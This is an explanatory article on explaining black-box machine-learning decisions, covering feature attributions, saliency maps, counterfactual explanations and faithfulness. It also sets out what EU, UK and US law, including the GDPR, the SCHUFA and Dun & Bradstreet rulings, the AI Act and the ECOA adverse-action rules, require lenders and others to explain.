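# Explaining black-box machine-learning decisions: what the law asks for and what saliency maps deliver

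## What is a black-box model, and what counts as explaining its decision?

A black-box model is a computer model whose outputs people can see without being able to follow how the model produced them. Banks, hospitals, employers and public authorities use such models to sort people and cases, for example to choose which applicants get a loan or which scans a doctor reads first. Most of these models are built with machine learning, in which software works out a rule from past examples instead of a programmer writing it. As a result, even the engineers who built a model may be unable to say why it produced a particular output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to provide those reasons.

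Two invented cases show what people want from an explanation. In the first, a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's model scores her application below the bank's cut-off, and the bank refuses her. She would want to know what counted against her, whether the bank had her details right and, if it did, what to change before she applies again. If the refusal was a mistake, she would want something she could use to get it reversed.

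Suppose a man has a chest X-ray after weeks of coughing, and an image model flags it as probable pneumonia. He would want to know what in the image led the model to flag it, whether that feature is a real sign of disease, and how often such flags are false alarms. Advice on how to get a different output would not help him, because he wants the output to be correct.

A purely mechanical answer would satisfy neither of them, even a true one such as "the bank's computer multiplied and added several thousand numbers, and the total was too low." In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) points out that people who ask "why?" after being refused a credit card want to know the cause and also want a justification, with reasons they could accept or dispute.

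### How a model turns facts into a decision

Both models are classifiers. A classifier takes facts about a case, called features, and assigns the case to a category, such as "will repay" or "will default". The loan model might use a few dozen features, including income, debts and years in the current job. The X-ray model's features are the brightness values of the pixels, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million features, none of which means anything to a doctor on its own.

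Developers train a classifier on past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans that borrowers did or did not repay. The training software computes the model's output for each case, measures how far the outputs are from the real outcomes, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. The developers then check the model on cases not used in training. Any pattern in the data that improves the predictions can end up in the parameters, whether or not a banker or doctor would rely on it.

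The model usually outputs a score, often an estimated probability between 0 and 1. Someone still has to choose a threshold that turns the score into a decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) give this rule for lending: the bank approves the loan when *p*(*x*) > *τ* and otherwise refuses it, where *x* is the applicant's features as the bank has recorded them, *p*(*x*) is the model's estimate of the probability that she will repay, and *τ* is the threshold.

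The bank chooses the threshold separately from the model. Google Research's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning* gives a hypothetical example in which a repaid loan earns the bank $300 and a default loses it $700. The expected profit on an applicant who will repay with probability *p* is then 300*p* − 700(1 − *p*), or 1,000*p* − 700, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.7. A bank that wanted to be right as often as possible would lend to everyone above 0.5. A profit-seeking bank will therefore refuse an applicant with a score of 0.62, even though she will probably repay. Explaining the refusal requires both the model's score and the bank's threshold.

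The rule also helps locate mistakes. The recorded features may be wrong, the estimate may be poor, or the estimate may be sound but the person may turn out differently, as when a reliable borrower loses her job. Wrong records can be common even when typing errors are rare. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary model that United States courts use in bail and parole decisions and that requires more than 130 factors. If people filling in the survey mistype 1 percent of the entries, more than half of the surveys will contain at least one error.

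### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

People use "black box" for several different obstacles to understanding a model. Rudin uses the term both for a model too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that its owner keeps secret. Müller adds that opacity depends on the person as well as the system, so a model can be opaque to an applicant but clear to the bank's engineers. Of these three obstacles, publishing the model removes only secrecy.

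**Trade secrecy.** The bank may know why it refused the loan and decline to say. Müller calls this "shallow opacity", since the party in power could remove it by disclosing its reasons. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists the usual motives for withholding them: protecting trade secrets, protecting other people's privacy, and stopping applicants from gaming the system.

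A model can be opaque to people who lack the training to understand it. If a bank published its whole formula, most applicants might still not understand it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, report the objection that even the output of an explanation tool takes statistical literacy and domain knowledge to read correctly, and that laypeople can't be presumed to have both. Disclosure helps such applicants only if they have an adviser who can interpret the material or the bank translates it into ordinary language.

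Engineers may be able to see every parameter of a model and still be unable to give a reason for its decision. This is normal for neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple calculations. Wachter and colleagues note that the internal state of a modern system can consist of millions of interdependent variables. The X-ray model is probably a convolutional neural network (CNN), a layered image model that slides small learned filters over a picture and combines their responses into a prediction. Publishing such a model shows an outside expert all of its calculations without explaining what they mean together. This is still useful because the expert can then alter the input, run the model again and see what changes. Many explanation tools work this way.

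Black-box models are often both secret and complex. A hospital may buy a neural network from a company that keeps the design secret. Even if a court forced the company to disclose the design, the network would still be too complex to understand easily.

### Readable models and after-the-fact explanations

One way to avoid complexity is to use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Suppose the bank used a points table: 30 points for an income above £25,000, 20 points for three years in the same job, 25 points for two years without a missed payment, and approval at 60. An applicant who earns £31,000, has never missed a payment and started her job two years ago gets 55 points, so the bank refuses her. She can check the sum herself and see that another year in the job would take her to 75.

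Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, offers a strict test for such models, which is that a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Whether a model passes depends more on its size than its type, so a points table with 5,000 rows would fail, as would a very deep decision tree. Small models can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a model may link vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu depending on whether it also includes features such as old age. A reader who takes the weight for vaccination at face value could therefore draw the wrong conclusion, even when the whole formula is visible.

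The alternative is to keep the complex model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after training. Developers like this approach because they do not have to give up any predictive performance. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, illustrate the main forms with a loan:

- A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in the prediction. It might show that a short length of employment did the most to sink the application and that an income of €75,000 did the most to support it.
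- A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heatmap over the pixels. On the X-ray, it might colour a patch of the lower left lung.
- A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the input that would have changed the decision. It might tell the applicant that five years of employment would have been enough for an approval.

All three are usually local explanations, which concern one decision. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for instance that every applicant with an income above €100,000 gets a loan. A points table provides both kinds. The developer of a neural network may be able to say something about one refusal but not state any general rule, and a general tendency may not hold for the applicant who is asking.

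A single output can prompt several questions. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" when a model labels a photograph of a dog. Fur texture may explain why the model chose husky over shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why it chose a dog over a cat. Similarly, the pixels that distinguish pneumonia from a healthy lung may not be the ones that distinguish it from fluid caused by heart failure. A radiologist who doesn't know which comparison a coloured patch refers to can easily misread it.

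Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations in general. She argues that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original model. She concludes that every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. This argument is strong against surrogate models, which are simple models that developers fit to imitate a complex one. It is weaker against a narrow statement about one case, such as Wachter and colleagues' example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have received a loan with an income of £45,000. Anyone with access to the model can test that statement by changing one number, and it may be exactly true, but it leaves out much of how the model works.

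### Faithfulness and plausibility

A convincing explanation is not necessarily accurate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process and "plausibility" for how convincing it is to people.

Suppose the bank's complex model depends almost entirely on the applicant's postcode. The bank adds a second program to write its refusal letters, which learned its phrasing from thousands of letters by human loan officers. The woman with the score of 0.62 receives a letter that gives the reason as low income relative to her debts. This sounds right to her, as it would to most bankers. An engineer then reruns her application with double the income, and the score rises only to 0.63, still below the threshold of 0.7. With her original income and a different postcode, the score is 0.81.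 The reason in the letter was plausible but unfaithful to the model. She may spend a year raising her income and still be refused, and she won't learn that the decision depended on her postcode, which she might have wanted to dispute.

A faithful letter would have looked odd, since few people expect a bank to refuse a loan over an address. Readers therefore cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where the stakes are legal, as when a judge takes the explanation of a predicted risk of reoffending to be the model's real reasoning.

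An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate model could predict the original model's outputs fairly well with a rule based on race, even though the original never uses race.

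Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness. They cannot observe a model's reasoning process directly, so they rely on proxies, such as deleting the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions and still treats measurement as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be strictly faithful for every input, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and cases. They also want developers to test supposedly interpretable models the same way, which would help check designers' claims that their models are readable.

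### Who asks for an explanation, and why

How faithful, simple and complete an explanation needs to be depends on who will use it. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) groups audiences by what they know and what they want. Developers know a lot about models but often little about lending or medicine. Bankers and doctors know their own fields well but often know little about models, and customers and patients may know little about either. The table adapts this grouping.

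| Who asks | Typical question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The person affected | Why did I get this result, and was it right? | To understand the decision, change the next one or challenge this one |
| The professional using the system | Should I follow this output for this patient or customer? | To decide when to rely on the model |
| The developer | What pattern did the model pick up, and where does it fail? | To find and fix faults |
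| The regulator, auditor or court | Did the system follow the rules, and who answers for the harm? | To check compliance and assign responsibility |

*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, a 2025 paper on explanation and the law, also lists deployers. These are the institutions, such as banks or hospitals, that have to defend their choice to use the model.

A person affected by a decision needs different information to challenge it than to get a better one next time. Freiesleben and colleagues define recourse as the route for someone who accepts that the decision was correct. A refused loan applicant, for example, could pay off a debt, become a better risk and then get the loan. Contestation is for someone who believes the decision was wrong because she would have repaid. Being told that £45,000 would have been enough helps her with recourse, but it does not show that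 refusing her at £30,000 was a mistake.

The two also differ from the question of whether anyone should use the model at all. Huang and Grote observe that developers and institutions must show that a model is reliable overall, while a person who contests a single decision has to find the error herself. She usually has the least access and the least training, which is one reason lawmakers in Europe and the United States have given some people a right to be told why a decision was made.

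An explanation that suits one audience may fail another. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), the formal documentation that regulators and auditors require can conflict with the simplicity end users look for and the efficiency developers want. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) notes that researchers created many explanation methods mainly to help developers and other researchers inspect models, and that it can be unclear whether those methods suit anyone else.

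## When does European law require an explanation?

Three European Union laws can entitle people to an explanation when software makes a decision about them or helps someone else make it. The most important so far is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and covers most organisations that handle personal data. A revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives a separate right to people who apply for consumer loans. The EU's 2024 AI Act gives a further right to people affected by certain high-risk AI systems. The three rights apply under different conditions, and how much a human contributed to the decision matters a lot.

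### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, which are those that no person meaningfully reviews, when they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The loan refusal in the earlier example would count if the bank's software sent it without anyone looking at the applicant's file. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The man with the chest X-ray would have no claim under Article 22 if a radiologist examined the image and made the diagnosis, even if the model's flag prompted the examination.

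*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule in Article 22 to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour on the basis of automated processing alone. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea to other decisions. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a decision still falls under Article 22 if the human check is only a token one, so a bank cannot escape the rule by having a clerk approve every score without reading it. The authorities also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so on their reading an organisation can break the law even if nobody affected has objected.

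The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may take a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

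Article 22(3) does not mention explanation. Under the nearest binding provision, Article 15(1)(h), a person can ask an organisation whether it makes such decisions about her and, if so, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decisions' significance and envisaged consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide the same information unprompted when it obtains her data. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which lists a right to an explanation of the decision reached among the proper safeguards. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation's articles but do not create duties on their own.

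### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2017, the year before the GDPR took effect, legal scholars disagreed about what these provisions required. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued that the GDPR required only a general description of how a system works, not the reasons for an individual decision. A bank can give the general description before anyone applies. It might publish that its model uses income, debts and time in the current job, and that it rejects applicants who score below 0.7. It can explain why a particular applicant scored 0.62 only after it has scored her.

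They relied on the text and its drafting history. The European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding articles, but the final compromise left it in the recital, suggesting that its omission from Article 22(3) was deliberate. The duties in Articles 13 and 14 arise when an organisation obtains the data, usually before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 repeats their wording, including the reference to "envisaged" consequences, so the three scholars read it as forward-looking too. They considered this a weakness in the law and proposed ways to fix it.

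Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. Under Article 15, the information has to be meaningful to the person affected, who usually has no technical training. Selbst and Powles thought it should at least allow her to exercise her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. A person can make an Article 15 request at any time, including after a refusal.

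Selbst and Powles also doubted that general and individual explanations were separate. Someone who knows the rule and her own data can often work out why she got her result. This is true of a points table but much less so of a neural network.

### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, first addressed a different gap. Many lenders buy credit scores from agencies such as SCHUFA, which holds credit records on most adults in Germany. An applicant known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and asked the agency for information about it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

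In *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held on 7 December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it in granting or refusing a contract. According to a commentary on the judgment, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the relevant evidence was that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would have let agencies avoid the protections of Article 22 altogether. Nobody might then have owed OQ an explanation, because the bank that took the decision generally did not know how the score came about, and the agency, which did know, had not decided anything.

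Scoring agencies are therefore subject to both Article 22 and the duty to provide meaningful information if their customers rely heavily enough on the scores. The SCHUFA judgment did not settle what that information must contain.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

That question reached the Court after a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract at €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in 2019. The agency had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it had shown her indicated very good credit.

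Winning did not get CK an explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, although it had sent her nothing new. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that the agency owed her at least four things:

- the personal data it had used to build each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
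- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this was required by EU law.

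On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced. The Court agreed with its adviser in the case, Richard de la Tour (2024), who had set out his view in *Opinion of Advocate General*. It mentioned Recital 71 but based much of its reasoning on the purpose of Article 15(1)(h), which is mainly to let people state their view and contest the decision. They cannot do that properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. This reasoning is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued, and the ruling rules out the claim that the GDPR requires only a general description in advance.

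The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" means that the explanation has to be faithful to the system. The earlier refusal letter would not comply, because it left out the postcode. In CK's case, too, what the agency had told her did not match the rating that lost her the contract. The CJEU held that if there was such a difference, the agency had to explain how it had arrived at the real rating.

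The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. An organisation therefore cannot satisfy the law merely by handing over a complex formula or algorithm, or by describing every step of the calculation in detail. The judges added that an organisation that uses a complicated model must still explain it at a level the person can follow. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must at least be able to understand which of their data the organisation used and how.

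The judgment suggests that a national court could find it sufficient for the organisation to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. In such a counterfactual explanation, the agency might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. The Court left the national court to decide whether this was enough for CK, and did not require it in other cases. This kind of explanation also helps more with recourse than with contestation.

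The Court gave CK less than the expert had recommended. She had a right to an intelligible explanation, which the formula alone would not have provided, but the Court did not endorse the comparison list that would have let her test that explanation. It did confirm that she could check whether the personal data were correct, under a different part of Article 15. The Vienna court had worried that an organisation could send false explanations if recipients could not verify them. That worry seems fair, because an ordinary applicant still has to take much of the explanation on trust unless a regulator or a judge examines the system for her.

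### Trade secrets

A regulator or judge can at least do so when an organisation pleads secrecy. Austrian law had generally excluded the right of access where an answer would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that national law cannot settle this conflict in advance. An organisation that believes the requested information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. That may be only part of the information, but the organisation cannot refuse the request outright.

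On 28 May 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) applied the ruling to another person's complaint against a credit agency. The complaint dated from 2018, and the court had suspended it until the CJEU decided CK's case. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the agency had answered the original request with three pages and denied making any automated decisions. It emerged during the proceedings that the agency had sent companies scores in 2016 and 2018 that indicated very good creditworthiness.

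The agency claimed trade secrecy, but it did not specify which information was secret and, despite repeated requests, did not submit the material to the court. The judges rejected the claim and, more than six years after the complaint, ordered the agency to give the complainant a proper explanation within four weeks or face enforcement. The order shows that the procedure for trade secrets can work, but also that a person may have to wait years for an explanation.

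### Proving that there was a decision

People who ask a scoring agency for an explanation may fail at an earlier stage, because they cannot show that anyone took a decision based on the score. In an Austrian case, a mail-order company had looked up a consumer's score in April 2019 and could automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments when a score was too low. The lower court thought that this possibility was enough to trigger Article 15(1)(h). Austria's Supreme Administrative Court disagreed and set the judgment aside on 11 June 2026 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). It held that the right depends on an actual automated decision with a significant effect on the person, and that the lower court had not established one.

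German appeal courts have ruled similarly. The OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) treats an abstract risk of a score influencing someone as insufficient under Article 22. Three weeks later, as its title indicates, the OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) rejected the claim of a person who had not shown that a decision rested substantially on the score.

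These rulings follow from SCHUFA, where the agency's score counted as a decision only because the bank relied on it so heavily. But they are hard on claimants. A shopper who never sees the option to pay by invoice may not realise that software withheld it, and the shop and the agency hold the records that would prove it. She can start by asking the shop for her data, but if it answers that an employee weighed the score along with other factors, she may have no right under the GDPR to an explanation from either company.

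### Enforcement

Regulators can act where individuals struggle to. In one Austrian case, the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft used scores from the credit agency KSV1870 to accept or reject customers automatically. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, Austria's data protection authority treated the supplier's automated rejection as lawful because it was necessary for entering into a contract, but reprimanded the supplier for explaining too little about it. The authority also banned the agency from using the complainant's data to calculate scores for such decisions without consent. The ban currently protects only the complainant, but in *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870*, the campaign group noyb hopes that the decision will end similar practices across the industry.

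The largest penalty came on 17 August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for how it shut drivers out of its platform between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* confirms that Article 22 was central to the case. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while locked out. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions.

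The investigation began with a complaint that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, worked with the Dutch authority on the case. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority relied on a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. Uber disputes this, and a spokesperson told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has since stopped the practices the authority objected to and has appealed, so the fine is not final.

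If the fine against Uber survives the appeal, it will be the second-largest under the GDPR. It gives companies a strong reason to involve a person in the decisions, but little guidance on what a good explanation looks like. The authority punished Uber for automating the decisions and for keeping drivers uninformed, so it did not have to decide whether a particular explanation of a fraud score would have been clear or accurate enough.

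### A separate right for borrowers

A bank can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR if an employee genuinely reviews each application. But Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also give their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

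For the refused applicant in the earlier example, this is probably the most useful of the three rights. She can ask the lender for an explanation without proving that the decision was solely automated or first finding out which agency supplied a score. The explanation must also cover the assessment of her own creditworthiness, so it is harder for the lender to answer with a general description of its system.

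The right does not cover mortgages, which come under a different directive. It probably does not cover an ordinary phone contract like CK's either, because the directive that grants it excludes from its definition of credit continuing services that customers pay for as they receive them. Each country implements the directive through its own legislation, so the exact procedure can differ between countries. There is no body of case law yet on what counts as a "comprehensible" explanation of a credit model, and courts may well draw on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

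### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers more than lending. It applies to decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, which include systems for assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, grading students and deciding on public benefits. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand an explanation from the deployer, which is the organisation using the system. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken" (quoted in Douglas, 2025, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*).

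Like the credit directive, Article 86 applies even if a human makes the final decision. Suppose an employer's software ranks 400 applications and a recruiter reads the top 20. An applicant in 150th place may struggle to use the GDPR if the employer can show that the recruiter also looked through the lower ranks. Under Article 86, she could still ask what part the ranking played in her rejection.

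She might learn little from the explanation. An employer might reply that the software ranked applicants by skills and experience, that the ranking decided whose application the recruiter read closely, and that she ranked too low. This arguably describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it does not explain why the software ranked her 150th. The law's wording also allows a stricter reading, in which the main elements include the features that lowered her ranking. The courts have not yet chosen between the two readings.

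Article 86 would not help the X-ray patient. It applies only to systems listed in Annex III, and medical devices mostly count as high-risk under a separate part of the Act that covers regulated products.

Under Article 86(3), the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. A refused borrower would therefore rely on the credit directive, and someone subject to a solely automated decision would rely on the GDPR. The overlap is not exact, because the three laws describe the explanation differently. In a case of solely automated hiring, a deployer could argue that the GDPR displaces Article 86 completely, while the applicant could reply that she is still entitled to whatever Article 86 adds.

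| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision, including a score on which someone else draws strongly | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision with significant adverse effects, based on output from most Annex III systems |
| Who must explain | The organisation that controls the processing, which can be a scoring agency | The lender | The organisation that uses the system |
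| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The assessment, including the logic, risks and effect of the automated processing | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Does it apply if a person makes the final decision? | Usually not, unless the review is a formality or the person draws strongly on a score | Yes | Yes |

It is unclear when people can start to use Article 86. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set a start date of 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Those obligations are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not obviously affect it. However, the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are also in Chapter III, so a deployer that receives a request before December 2027 may reply that it does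 not yet have a high-risk system to explain.

### Pressure to relax Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changing the GDPR. Article 22 would list the circumstances in which organisations may take solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The new text would also make clear that an organisation can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the same decision. Banks would find it easier to defend automatic refusals, but Article 15 would still require them to provide meaningful information. Austria's data protection authority expected negotiations on the wider package to last at least two to three years (Datenschutzbehörde, *Newsletter Nr. 03/25*, 2025). As of October 2026, Rijo still described the original Article 22 as the law in force.

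The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already relaxed the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. British organisations may now generally make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, and the old restriction still applies mainly to sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it.

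The safeguards in Article 22C include information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. A refused applicant in Britain therefore keeps most of the means that Article 22(3) gave her to challenge a decision, but she can no longer object merely because the lender automated it without her consent or a contractual need. She also cannot rely on the CJEU's account of what she must be told, because CJEU rulings made after 2020 do not bind British courts, though the courts may consider *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

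## What explanations do United States law and courts require?

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR that gives people information about automated decisions. A person's rights depend on who made the decision and what it was about. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to give reasons, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) imposes further duties on anyone who acts on a credit report. Courts, state schools and benefit agencies must provide the due process the Constitution guarantees. California and Colorado have added their own rules, with duties that begin on 1 January 2027.

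### The adverse action notice

Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to stop discrimination in lending, and two years later it added a duty to give reasons. The details are in Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives specific reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to reply. The rule also applies when a lender closes an account or worsens its terms.

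Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Regulation B covers decisions by people as well as by software, so the applicant doesn't have to prove that the decision was automated. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give its reasons orally, and a business applicant with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them.

The notice must state the principal reasons specifically. A lender cannot write only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The bank would therefore have to tell the woman with the score of 0.62 more than that its threshold was 0.7.

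The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In machine-learning terms, the explanation must be faithful. The lender must include a principal reason even if it would puzzle the applicant. For example, if the age of her car counted heavily against her, the notice must mention it.

In other ways the rule requires little. The lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the application, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". No fixed number of reasons is required, though according to the commentary more than four are unlikely to help. Lenders can choose among several methods for picking the reasons. If software scores an application and a loan officer then reviews it, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed.

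Many lenders work from Form C-1, a sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. It has checkboxes for 23 reasons, such as "length of employment" and "excessive obligations in relation to income", and a space for others. A lender that uses the form properly meets its duty to give reasons, but it can't just tick the nearest box. If a lender counts only references from banks, for instance, it must write "insufficient bank references" instead of the broader "insufficient credit references" printed on the form.

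The bank's model in the earlier example depended almost entirely on the applicant's postcode, and the form has no box for that reason. Two of the boxes concern how long and how permanently she has lived at her address, but none concerns its location. The bank would have to write the postcode in the space for other reasons. Its actual letter, which gave low income relative to her debts as the reason, would break the rule even though the form lists that reason.

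### Key factors behind a credit score

Under the FCRA, a lender that used a credit score from an outside agency must usually also give the applicant the score and the key factors that lowered it. The Act defines these factors as the relevant reasons for that person's score, in order of their effect. It generally limits them to four, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries was one of them. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) notes that the FCRA's notice duties also apply to landlords, insurers and employers who act on a consumer report, whereas ECOA's apply only to creditors.

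The key factors explain the score, but they may not explain the lender's decision. Suppose an agency gives an applicant a mediocre score because her card balances are high, and the bank then refuses her because she has just changed jobs. The FCRA disclosure would list the balances, but ECOA requires the bank to give the job change as a reason. Paying off her cards would not address the reason she was refused. The Bureau's commentary therefore states that a list of key factors does not satisfy ECOA.

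The notice also names the agency and tells the applicant that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute any errors in it. According to the sample wording, the agency "played no part in our decision" and cannot supply the reasons for it. In *SCHUFA*, by contrast, the CJEU treated the agency's score as a decision in its own right. The American approach limits the gap in explanation by requiring the lender to give the applicant specific reasons even when it bought the score from someone else.

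### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

Regulation B was written with points tables and loan officers in mind, and a lender using a neural network might not know the reasons for its own decisions. In May 2022 the CFPB addressed this problem in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a policy statement for agencies that enforce consumer finance law. It concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence.

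In an endnote, the Bureau observed that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This went further than most European guidance on explanation tools because it put the burden on the lender to show that the tool was accurate.

The second circular, in September 2023, was about vague reasons. Some lenders' models use data that applicants would not expect, such as where they shop. If a model refused someone because of her profession, the Bureau thought that "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender saw profession as a guide to future earnings. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of her shopping, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague as well. The lender would likely have to give details such as the type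 of shop or the goods she bought.

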